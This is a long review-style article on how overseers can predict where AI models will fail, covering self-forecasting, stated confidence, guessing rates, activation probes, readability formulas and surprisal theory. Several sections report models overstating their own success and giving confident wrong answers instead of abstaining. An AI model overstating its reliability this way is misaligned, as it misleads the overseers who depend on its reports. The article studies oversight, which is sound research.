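The result for rewording also holds outside mathematics. Bao and colleagues tested three models on reading comprehension, logical deduction and a mix of academic subjects. Perturbation inconsistency correlated positively with population difficulty in all nine combinations of model and test, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.48. Token entropy was less reliable, and its correlation was negative in some combinations.

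### Whether models can say what they will get wrong

An overseer usually wants to know whether a particular model will fail a task, and the easiest way to find out is to ask it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most ranked the tasks better than chance, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except within the Claude family. The researchers switched off written reasoning so that models couldn't solve the task before forecasting, which may have made some forecasts worse.

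In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine paid tasks in turn, which they could accept or decline. Models earned a dollar for each success and lost one for each failure, and the tasks were chosen so that a model could solve about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half and made a growing profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting and roughly broke even. Sonnet had mainly become more cautious, and its forecasts got no better at distinguishing tasks it could solve from those it couldn't.

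Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested coding agents on 100 larger software tasks. They had a second copy of the same model forecast whether the agent would succeed. In one version, it made the forecast before the attempt, when it could read the code but not run it. In another, it made the forecast afterwards, when it could also see the proposed solution. In a third, they told it to look for bugs before forecasting.

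| Model | Actual success | Average forecast afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the solution did not improve the forecasts, perhaps because a plausible-looking solution raised the models' confidence. But with only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. The 95% interval for Claude's score of 0.64 before the attempt runs from 0.49 to 0.78. Gemini's forecasts before the attempt averaged 99%, so they could barely rank the tasks.

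Overconfidence alone is easy to correct if an overseer has past results. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts to fit its record, and the average gap between forecast and actual success fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But a forecaster that gave every task a 35% chance of success would also close the gap, and would be useless for choosing between tasks. Rescaling doesn't change how the forecasts rank tasks, which is their weaker part.

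The ranking looked somewhat better in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each. The model then spent about three weeks on them. After the researchers removed conjectures that were already settled or badly stated, 87 remained. The forecasts implied that the model would settle about 54 of these, but it settled nine.

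The forecasts still had an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are too few for a precise estimate (a rough 95% interval is 0.5 to 0.9), and some of them relied on the same method. The model had also chosen the conjectures itself, so the result doesn't show how well it would rank problems it expected to fail at.

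On ordinary questions, recent models differ in how they express confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100, while Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but two models gave better probabilities than the human tester. Training may contribute to poor calibration. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe their own behaviour accurately, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can worsen it.

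### How often current models guess

Declining to answer is a yes-or-no form of stated confidence. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that benchmarks AI models, introduced a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience because tests without a penalty for wrong answers encourage guessing. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 30 wrongly and declines 10, its rate is 75%.

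In autumn 2026, OpenAI's leading models differed widely in how often they guessed on questions they couldn't answer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The apparent rise from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra may mean little, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed, added and revised questions in October.

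A low rate shows that a model declines some questions, but not that it declines the right ones, since a model that declined everything would score 0%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test despite guessing so often. Artificial Analysis noted that the rate fell by 41 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. This suggests that the rate depends heavily on how developers train models to handle doubt, as well as on how well the models can detect it. An overseer can therefore treat GPT-6 Astra's decision to answer as stronger evidence that the answer is right than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

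### Cost and access

The signals differ in what an overseer needs and in when they become available:

| Signal | What the overseer needs | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the prompt | Activations, and labelled problems to fit the probe | Before the answer |
| Stated confidence | An ordinary interface and one short reply | Before or after the answer |
| Solution length | One answer and its token count | After the answer |
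| Mean token entropy | One answer and the probabilities of its tokens | After the answer |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers and a way to compare their meanings | After several answers |
| Perturbation inconsistency | Several checked rewordings and an answer to each | After several answers |

A fitted probe adds almost no computation per question, because the model has to process the prompt anyway. Sampling can take much more. In one of Bao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B averaged 4,143 tokens per answer, so seven answers of that length would take about 29,000 tokens. Rewording the question also takes seven calls to write the new versions and at least seven more to check that they still have the same meaning.

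Some versions of a signal require more access to the model than others. *ShED-HD* (2025) describes a form of semantic entropy that only counts sampled answers, so it works through any interface that returns text. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements, uses a form that also requires the probability of each sampled answer, which some interfaces don't provide.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* combines the two approaches by fitting a probe to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single answer. Most of the sampling then happens while training the probe. The labels come from the model's own samples, so nobody has to know the right answers. But like semantic entropy itself, such a probe would miss questions on which a model is consistently wrong.

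### Probes and outward behaviour on the same items

Few studies directly compare probes with outward behaviour, and most of them use stated confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the probabilities that a model stated after reasoning about future events. On the same 3,020 attempts, the two distinguished right from wrong answers almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probabilities.

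The probe was better calibrated, with an average gap between predicted and actual accuracy of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. When the model stated a probability of 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. Rescaling the stated probabilities against past outcomes, as Kaddour and colleagues did, might remove much of this difference. Stated confidence was also fragile, since its AUROC dropped to 0.587 on questions from one news outlet, Al Jazeera.

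Other comparisons gave mixed results. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a direction in the activations usually outperformed stated confidence on factual questions. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that, for one of the coding agents they studied, a count of text length and turns ranked attempts across tasks better than the probes did.

The evidence is even weaker for repeated sampling and rewording. Bao and colleagues did not fit probes, and their results can't be compared with Lugoloobi and Russell's. Although both groups used AMC problems, Lugoloobi and Russell's probes predicted human difficulty, while Bao and colleagues compared their signals with the failure rate of other models. Fitting a probe to that failure rate on the same 500 problems would show whether activations provide any information that the answers don't.

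## Whether what is hard for people is hard for models

Probes predict how hard a problem is for people more accurately than they predict whether the model will solve it. But predictions of human difficulty help an overseer find failures only if models tend to fail on the problems that people find hard. This overlap is moderate in competition mathematics and almost absent in one test on very hard problems. Models also fail some questions that almost anyone can answer.

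Researchers estimated difficulty from text long before language models existed, mostly to match books to readers. Their formulas are a useful comparison for probes because both have several of the same weaknesses.

### Readability formulas

In 1893 Lucius Sherman, a professor of English literature, showed that English sentences had shrunk from about 50 words before Elizabethan times to 23 in his own day. *The Principles of Readability* (DuBay, 2004) dates the first readability formula to 1923, when Bertha Lively and Sidney Pressey wanted to help schools choose science textbooks without too many technical terms. They used a list of 10,000 English words, ranked by frequency, that the psychologist Edward Thorndike had published in 1921. By 1981 there were more than 200 formulas, most of which combined measures of vocabulary and sentence length.

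Flesch (1948), in *A new readability yardstick*, introduced the one that became the most widely used, Reading Ease:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

A text that scores 100 is extremely easy, and one that scores 0 is practically unreadable. Flesch, in *How to Write Plain English*, gives the example "John has a profound affection for Mary", which has seven words and eleven syllables:

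206.835 − 1.015 × 7 − 84.6 × (11 / 7) = 206.835 − 7.1 − 132.9 = 66.8

That counts as plain English, suitable for 8th and 9th grade. *Time* magazine scored 52, the *Harvard Law Review* 32 and the US tax code minus 6. The formula weights word length heavily, so an extra tenth of a syllable per word lowers the score as much as making every sentence eight words longer.

Researchers usually checked readability formulas against the McCall-Crabbs tests, which are short passages with multiple-choice questions for schoolchildren. DuBay reports that Reading Ease correlates 0.70 with the 1925 version and 0.64 with the 1950 version, so it accounts for a little under half of the variation in difficulty between passages.

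*Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas* (Anderson and Davison, 1986) argues that the evidence for readability formulas looks stronger than it is. Researchers typically averaged the results of all students in a grade and used texts that ranged from very easy to very hard, and both choices raise correlations. In one 1966 study, features of the text explained 80% to 85% of the variation in comprehension. When other researchers repeated it with only seventh-grade students and texts suitable for them, the figure fell to between 20% and 40%. The same effect could inflate the AMC probes' results, since those problems range from a contest for younger pupils to the Harvard-MIT tournament.

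Anderson and Davison also doubt that long words and sentences cause much of a text's difficulty. Splitting a sentence improves its readability score but can remove the word that shows how its ideas are connected. "I moved the switch. The lights went off" doesn't make clear whether moving the switch put the lights out or was an attempt to get them back on. Adding "because" makes this clear but lengthens the sentence. In an experiment with jury instructions, adults remembered no more after an editor shortened the words and sentences. They remembered more when the editor reorganised the text around its main points, although its readability score hardly changed.

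Formulas also work poorly on material written for adults. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight of them with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. Reading Ease had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings, and Flesch-Kincaid, a later version that gives a US school grade, had a correlation of 0.16. Five language models rated the same summaries, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.56. Most formulas placed one summary at college level or above, probably because of terms such as "acute respiratory distress syndrome". People rated it 4.05 out of 5 for ease, and it explained that the syndrome is a very serious lung disease. With 60 summaries these correlations are imprecise, and Cachola and colleagues picked the best of three prompts on the same data, which favours the language models.

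*Readability Reconsidered* (2025) supports the ranking with results from five datasets, where metrics based on language models had correlations of up to 0.73 with human judgements. It also shows how much a formula's performance can vary between datasets, as the Automated Readability Index had a correlation of 0.07 on one and 0.56 on another.

*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) used people's eye movements to measure how much more easily they read simplified texts than the originals. Newer scoring methods, however, did not predict this better than older ones. Language models may therefore be good at predicting which texts people call readable without being better than older methods at predicting how smoothly people read them.

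A readability formula can also end up measuring a text's topic. *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts* (2026) derives this mathematically for texts generated by a topic model, which treats a document as a mixture of topics, each with its own typical vocabulary. In that setting, a long article on immunology would score poorly because of its topic, however well the writer explained it. Difficulty probes may have a similar problem, since Lee and colleagues' correlations dropped sharply once they controlled for topic, prompt length and the model's uncertainty.

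### Easy to read and hard to solve

Even a perfect readability score would measure only the effort of reading. Fermat's last theorem takes one sentence to state:

If n is a whole number greater than 2, no three positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

Flesch's rules count a symbol as a word of one syllable, which gives this sentence 24 words and 31 syllables:

206.835 − 1.015 × 24 − 84.6 × (31 / 24) = 206.835 − 24.4 − 109.3 = 73.2

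By Flesch's table, a 7th-grade student can easily read the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and it scores higher for readability than *Reader's Digest*, which scores 65. Pierre de Fermat wrote the claim down around 1637, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it.

Probes on mathematics problems detect far more than text length, which barely predicted difficulty for people in Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests. Vocabulary predicted it much better. The researchers did not test a readability formula, which would be an easy baseline to add.

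### Probes on new collections of text

The closest thing to a direct comparison of probes and readability features comes from language teaching. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) used 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine collections in seven languages. Each essay was labelled with a level on the Common European Framework, which runs from A1 (beginner) to C2 (near-native). They fitted probes to the activations of seven language models trained to produce text embeddings. The labels describe the writer's ability, not how hard the essay is to read, but both depend on vocabulary and sentence structure.

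For comparison, they trained a predictor on only essay length, average sentence length and average word length. The last two resemble the inputs to Flesch's formula. The table gives each method's quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and a two-level mistake counts four times as much as a one-level mistake.

| Predictor | New essays from the same collections | Essays from a collection left out of training |
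|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Three length features | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The probes' scores fell by about a third on unfamiliar collections, and their lead over the length features shrank from 0.14 to 0.04. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned traits specific to each collection, such as its language and essay topics, instead of proficiency in general.

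That conclusion is probably mostly right, but the labels may account for part of the loss. One collection took its levels from the course each learner attended, while another converted judges' comparisons of pairs of essays into levels. A "B2" may not mean the same thing in both, and even a perfect measure of proficiency would lose some accuracy when moving between them. The averages also include layers where the probes perform badly. At the best layer for each probe, the seven models averaged between 0.40 and 0.48 on unfamiliar collections, a clearer lead over the length features. However, choosing the layer after seeing the results makes the probes look better than they are.

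Difficulty predictors also lose accuracy when moved between collections of mathematics problems. In *How Hard is Math?*, Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026) trained ModernBERT, a small language model, to predict the difficulty level that experts had given a competition problem, using the problem and a human solution. They took 200 problems at each of six levels from each of two collections, HARP and Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, the average error rose from 0.60 levels when the model was trained on Omni-MATH to 0.86 when it was trained on HARP. On HARP, it rose from 0.82 when the model was trained on HARP to 1.07 when it was trained on Omni-MATH. This is not a test of linear probes, because they updated the whole model, but Lee and colleagues' probes also became much less accurate when moved from DeepMath to MATH500. An overseer needs to measure a difficulty predictor's accuracy on a new source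 of tasks before using it there.

### How far human and model difficulty agree

Bao and colleagues found that human-derived labels correlated with population difficulty at 0.354 on HARP (95% interval 0.28 to 0.43) and 0.535 on E2H-AMC (0.47 to 0.60). These correlations suggest how well an accurate measure of human difficulty would track models' failures, if an overseer had one.

We can estimate from these figures that the problem people find harder is also the one more models fail in about 62% of pairs of HARP problems and 69% of pairs of AMC problems, compared with 50% by chance. These estimates ignore ties and assume that both kinds of difficulty have roughly bell-shaped distributions.

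Part of the shortfall arises because eight models give only a coarse measure of how hard problems are for models in general. The agreement between two groups of four models, 0.46 on HARP and 0.82 on AMC, allows a rough correction. With agreement at those levels, even a perfect predictor of what models in general find hard would reach only about 0.79 on HARP and 0.95 on AMC against the eight-model ranking. Correcting for that limit raises the agreement with human difficulty to about 0.45 on HARP and 0.56 on AMC. Most of the disagreement remains, so people and models seem to find partly different problems hard.

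A probe also adds its own errors. If a probe has a correlation of 0.85 with human difficulty on AMC problems and carries no other information about model failures, its correlation with population difficulty would be around 0.45. An overseer with records of a particular model's results can do better by fitting a probe to them, as Lugoloobi and colleagues did for GPT-OSS-20B. That probe's predictions moved further from human difficulty as the reasoning budget grew.

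The overlap was much smaller on very hard problems. Helzerman and colleagues collected 360 problems from the Putnam Competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest, and the entrants' scores. Experts place these problems at levels 7, 8 and 9 on a ten-point difficulty scale. Human scores followed the levels closely, with a correlation of 0.80, but the average accuracy of six models stayed flat across the three levels. The length of the models' solutions and the probability of their least likely token were also nearly unrelated to the levels, with correlations below 0.10.

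Such a narrow range of levels would weaken most correlations, but the correlation for people was still strong. The choice of models is a more serious problem. Helzerman and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and five open models with at most 27 billion parameters, none of them trained for long reasoning. If such models mostly fail or guess on Putnam problems, their accuracy will not vary with difficulty. The automatic judge also adds noise, because it agrees with human graders only 86% of the time. The result shows that expert levels barely predict where weak models fail among very hard problems. It is not yet known whether this also holds for current reasoning models.

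### Failures on questions that people find easy

A moderate correlation would still be useful if models never failed below some level of human difficulty, because an overseer could then leave the easy cases unchecked. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested for such a level in several generations of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models, using tasks that included addition and anagrams. Questions that people found easy were easier for the models too, but the researchers found no range of easy questions in which the later models made no mistakes or people reliably caught them. Later models were also more likely to give a plausible wrong answer to a question they couldn't answer, where early models had often avoided answering, and the people checking these answers frequently missed errors on hard questions.

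Those models are now several generations old, and current ones rarely fail at addition. The car-wash question suggests that isolated failures persist, since most people answered it correctly in 2026 and most models got it wrong. A filter based on human difficulty would miss some of these failures, but a single question that spread because models failed it can't show how common they are.

### Whether models know what students find hard

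An overseer without access to activations could ask a model how hard people would find a problem. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested more than 20 models in fields such as medicine and mathematics and found that they did this poorly. Larger models were not reliably better. The models tended to agree with one another rather than with students, and those that were good at solving the problems often gave worse estimates. Telling models to answer like weaker students didn't fix the estimates, because the models had trouble imitating a student's limitations.

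This seems to conflict with the high correlations that probes achieve, but a probe is fitted to problems with known human difficulty, so it picks out whatever in the activations predicts that difficulty. A model asked for an estimate isn't given this data, and its training may not have connected the information in its activations to the estimates it states. The two methods were also tested on different sets of problems. A fair comparison would use the same exam questions for both and give the model some examples with student results.

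### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Success rates and ratings work poorly for long tasks, such as fixing a large program, because few people will attempt each one. An alternative is to measure how long a skilled person needs. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, uses this measure to define a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates the horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures. The method resembles the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time in place of item difficulty and the horizon in place of ability.

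The measure is only informative if models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. That is plausible for software, where a longer task usually has more steps that can go wrong. But a task may take a person a week either because it needs a new idea or because it involves copying figures from thousands of files, which a model can do quickly.

A model with a ten-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take people ten hours and will fail some that take far less, so an overseer should also be careful not to treat the horizon as a guarantee. The car-wash question, for example, takes a person a few seconds. As horizons lengthen, human time also becomes less useful for sorting everyday work, because most tasks fall well below the horizon and the remaining failures must have causes other than task length.

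### What makes a question hard for models

Cui and colleagues looked for those causes. They used questions from GSM8K, from a set of logic puzzles in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, and from WinoGrande, in which the solver fills a blank in a sentence using common sense. They fitted the Rasch model to the answers of thousands of language models, then showed Gemini 3.1 Pro groups and pairs of hard and easy questions and asked it to propose explanations for the difference. They kept the explanations that best predicted difficulty on other questions.

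The table lists some of the features they found. "Extra difficulty" is the gap in average difficulty between questions with and without the feature.

| Questions | Feature | Extra difficulty | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Results of early steps feed later calculations | 1.50 | 51% |
| GSM8K | Solver must work out a rate, ratio or percentage | 2.04 | 9% |
| GSM8K | Reference answer contains an error | 3.70 | 1% |
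| Logic puzzles | Solver must put at least five things in order | 1.43 | 24% |
| Logic puzzles | Answer depends on reconstructing the full order | 1.35 | 17% |
| WinoGrande | Causal chain has an unstated step | 0.92 | 26% |

A gap of 1.5 on the Rasch scale is large. A model with a 50% chance of answering one question correctly would have an 18% chance on another that is 1.5 harder.

Most of these features would probably trouble people too, which may help explain why human and model difficulty overlap at all, though Cui and colleagues did not test people. The exception is wrong reference answers, which have the largest effect in the table. They make a question look extremely hard because a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. Anyone who estimates difficulty from benchmark results therefore risks sending a reviewer to problems whose answer key is wrong.

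To check whether the features cause difficulty, Cui and colleagues had a language model edit questions to add or remove one feature at a time. In one GSM8K problem, Bernie's four dogs need to walk an average of 3 miles a day, and the solver must work out the last dog's distance from the other three dogs' distances. The easier version has three dogs and the same answer. The researchers then gave the original and edited questions to a smaller group of models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

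| Edit | GSM8K accuracy, before and after | Logic puzzles, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Make harder | 45.0% → 29.8% | 60.6% → 36.8% |
| Make easier | 25.6% → 57.8% | 36.8% → 65.3% |

The edits that made questions easier are better evidence than the edits that made them harder. Accuracy can fall after any edit, because the editor may have introduced a mistake or because the models had memorised the original, but neither would explain the gain of about 30 points on the easier questions.

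Cui and colleagues also compared ways of predicting the difficulty of new questions, including a linear probe on the final token's activations in Gemma-3-4B. The table shows the share of variation in difficulty that each method explained. A negative value means the method did worse than guessing the average every time.

| Predictor | GSM8K | Logic puzzles | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.02 |
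| RoBERTa, a small language model trained for the task | 0.36 | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown ten examples | 0.35 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shown ten examples | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Features in plain language | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.09 |

The features did better than the probe on all three sets, and adding them to the probe raised its score on GSM8K by almost 0.2, so they contain information that the probe missed. The comparison somewhat favored the features, because a newer Gemini model decided which features each question had, and at least one feature requires seeing the reference answer, which an overseer won't have for a new problem.

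None of the methods worked well on WinoGrande. Volunteers agreed only to a limited extent with its model-derived difficulty ranking, and from this Cui and colleagues calculate that a predictor could explain at most about 45% of the variation. The best method reached a fifth of that ceiling.

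## What surprisal shows about human reading difficulty and where it fails

Surprisal scores each word using a language model's predictions, so it is closer to the difficulty probes than a readability formula, which gives a whole text one score and needs no model. Researchers have compared surprisal with human reading times for more than two decades. It reliably predicts which words in ordinary text take people longer to read. But it far underestimates how much people slow down on sentences that mislead them, and surprisal from larger models usually predicts reading times less well.

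### Surprisal theory

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

With a base-2 logarithm, the unit is the bit. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another. Here is a short sentence with invented probabilities:

| Word | Probability in context | Surprisal (bits) |
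|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 |
| baby | 1/512 | 9 |
| ate | 1/128 | 7 |
| something | 1/16 | 4 |
| sour | 1/64 | 6 |

The probabilities of the words in a sentence multiply, so their surprisals add. The total here is 29 bits, so this exact sentence has a probability of about 1 in 537 million. Context can change a word's surprisal a great deal. If the previous sentence was "The baby's face puckered", the probability of "sour" might rise to 1/2, and its surprisal would fall from 6 bits to 1.

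Surprisal theory holds that the effort of processing a word grows in proportion to its surprisal. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, trace the idea to papers by John Hale (2001) and Roger Levy (2008). Hale proposed that the probabilities a program assigns to sentence structures predict how long people take over each word. Levy described the effort as that of dividing limited resources among possible interpretations.

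Levy's version explains why difficulty should follow a logarithm. Suppose a reader assigns a probability to every way the sentence might turn out. A new word rules out all the versions that don't contain it. If the word had probability P, the remaining versions had a total probability of P before the word and 1 after it, so each one's probability grows by a factor of 1/P. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a set of probabilities has moved, is the average logarithm of that factor. Here it equals log₂(1/P), which is the word's surprisal.

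On a rival account, readers save time by preparing for likely words. Preparation helps only to the extent that the guess is right, so the time saved should be proportional to the probability itself. The two accounts differ most on unlikely words. If a word's probability drops from 1% to 0.01%, the reader could hardly have prepared for it in either case, so the rival account predicts almost no change in reading time. But surprisal rises by 6.6 bits, as much as when the probability drops from 100% to 1%.

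### How researchers measure reading and score the fit

In self-paced reading, people press a key to reveal each word, and the time between presses is the reading time. Eye tracking gives several measures for each word, including first fixation duration, which is the length of the first look. Gaze duration adds up all the looks before the eyes first leave the word, and total reading time also includes any later returns. Some of a word's difficulty shows up in the reading times of the next word or two, so researchers usually include the properties of preceding words in their analysis.

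Long and rare words take more time whatever the context. To find out whether surprisal adds anything, Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, fit one regression with simple properties such as word length and another that also includes surprisal. They then compare the two on words left out of the fitting:

gain = log f(reading time | simple properties and surprisal) − log f(reading time | simple properties)

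Here f is the probability density that a regression assigns to the time people actually took. A positive average gain means that surprisal helps.

The gains are typically small. In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) report an average gain of 0.012 per word from the surprisal of the current and previous words across eight English datasets, which corresponds to a little over 2% of the variation their baseline left unexplained. The baseline was demanding because it already included each word's frequency and its probability given only the word before it.

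### Evidence from large datasets and several languages

Smith and Levy (2013) combined a language model with two large sets of reading times and found that the logarithmic relation held over a millionfold range of probabilities. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on six English datasets with more than 2.2 million observations. It used probabilities from five language models, ranging from simple word counts to GPT-3, and a statistical method that allowed the relation to take almost any shape. Reading time rose close to linearly with surprisal. It kept rising for words with probabilities below about 2%, where it would have levelled off if preparation for likely words fully explained the effect.

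The main contrary result comes from a 2021 experiment by Trevor Brothers and Gina Kuperberg, who wrote their own test sentences and found that reading time varied linearly with a word's probability, not with its logarithm. FORRT's replication catalogue entry *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic* reports that a 2026 eye-tracking replication found a logarithmic relation instead. The original used self-paced reading, which might explain part of the difference, but most of the evidence now favours a logarithmic relation.

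Wilcox and colleagues tested the theory beyond English, using eye-tracking data from speakers of eleven languages in five families, including Korean, Turkish, Hebrew and Finnish. Participants all read the same twelve encyclopedia-style articles in their own language. Surprisal improved predictions of reading time in all eleven languages, and a straight line fit the relationship as well as more flexible curves did. In most languages, adding the average surprisal a reader should expect before seeing the next word improved the predictions further, which suggests that people also slow down when they anticipate difficulty.

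### Worse predictions from larger models

Early studies found that the better a language model predicted text, the better its surprisal predicted reading times. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found the opposite for 17 models with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. It used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read stories and eye-tracking data from ten people who read newspaper editorials. On both datasets, every step up in size within each of the three model families made the fit worse.

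A follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023), traced eight Pythia models through training on the same text in the same order. For most of them, surprisal fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens, when model size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, after about 300 billion tokens, the larger the model, the worse the fit. This reconciles the conflicting studies, because the early ones used models that were too small, or were trained on too little text, to get past the peak.

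The decline also appears in brain scans. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, used surprisal from 17 models to predict activity in the brain's language areas. One dataset came from 78 people who listened to stories, and a much smaller one came from people who read short passages. Larger models predicted activity significantly less well in both datasets, though the decline in the smaller one was no longer significant when Lin and Schuler averaged over participants.

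### Rare words and simple word sequences

Oh and Schuler attribute this to large models becoming "superhuman" at prediction. Their larger models increasingly underestimated the time people spend on nouns and adjectives, especially names. Suppose a newspaper editorial mentions a little-known minister. A model that has read thousands of articles about that government might give the surname a probability of 1/4, or 2 bits, while a typical reader would give it a probability nearer 1/1,024, or 10 bits. The model's surprisal then predicts a reading time that is much too short. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) supports this explanation with four model families and four datasets. As models grew, surprisal's fit to reading times declined most on the rarest words. Models learn to predict these words late in training, and larger models predict them more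 accurately.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose instead that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics of short word sequences, such as how often one word follows another. They note that people usually look at a word for less than 250 milliseconds, and that the brain must plan the next eye movement well before that time is up. At that point the brain is still retrieving the meaning of the previous word, so the decision to move on often can't depend on a full understanding of the context.

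In text collections of up to trillions of tokens, a word's overall frequency and its probability given the previous word correlated better with reading times than statistics over longer sequences did. During the training of three families of models, the versions whose surprisal most resembled the two-word statistics also tended to fit reading times best. For the Pythia models, the correlation between this resemblance and the fit to the time people first spend on a word was 0.993 in one eye-tracking dataset and 0.967 in another.

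Those correlations can't show that sequence statistics are the cause, because many things about a model change together during training. Chinese provides a harder test. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese and tested them on three eye-tracking datasets. The table gives the gain in log-likelihood for total reading time, averaged over the later part of training. The gains are totals over each dataset, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

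| Text | 14M parameters | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models did better on the novel but worse on the encyclopedia-style passages and, past a medium size, on the news reports. The sequence account doesn't explain this contrast. During training, the largest model's resemblance to three-word statistics fell from its peak by the same amount on the novel and the news reports (0.19 on a correlation scale), but its fit to total reading time fell by only 3% on the novel, compared with 24% on the news reports. Genre may matter, but Zhu and colleagues tested only one novel, so they can't separate the effect of genre from that of the dataset's other features.

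The two explanations overlap, because a model that uses distant context to predict a rare name also moves away from simple sequence statistics. Either could partly explain the decline in the datasets that show one. Memorisation of the reading passages is a less likely cause, since Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that the decline persists in models that were not trained on any of them.

Models' predictions may also resemble one another more than they resemble people's. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared the probabilities that small models gave to sentence endings with how often people supplied those endings. The highest correlation between a model and people was 0.43, while GPT-2 and Pythia correlated 0.92 with each other. The gap between these correlations somewhat overstates how much models differ from people, because it is hard to measure accurately how often people give rare answers.

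### Garden-path sentences

A garden-path sentence leads the reader to an interpretation that later turns out to be wrong. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give this example:

The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef.

Most readers first think the girl is feeding a lamb. That reading fails at "was", and they have to work out that someone fed lamb to the girl. Adding "who was" before "fed" removes the ambiguity. The garden-path effect is the extra time readers need without those two words.

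In a self-paced reading experiment that Timkey and colleagues describe, this effect was more than 300 milliseconds over "was" and the two words after it. Surprisal from GPT-2 was higher in the ambiguous version, as the theory predicts, but only by about 4 bits. In ordinary sentences, each extra bit of surprisal was associated with about 2 milliseconds of extra reading time, so surprisal predicts an effect of about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small. To account for the full effect at that rate, the three words together would have to be about 150 bits more surprising in the ambiguous version, or roughly 10⁴⁵ times less probable.

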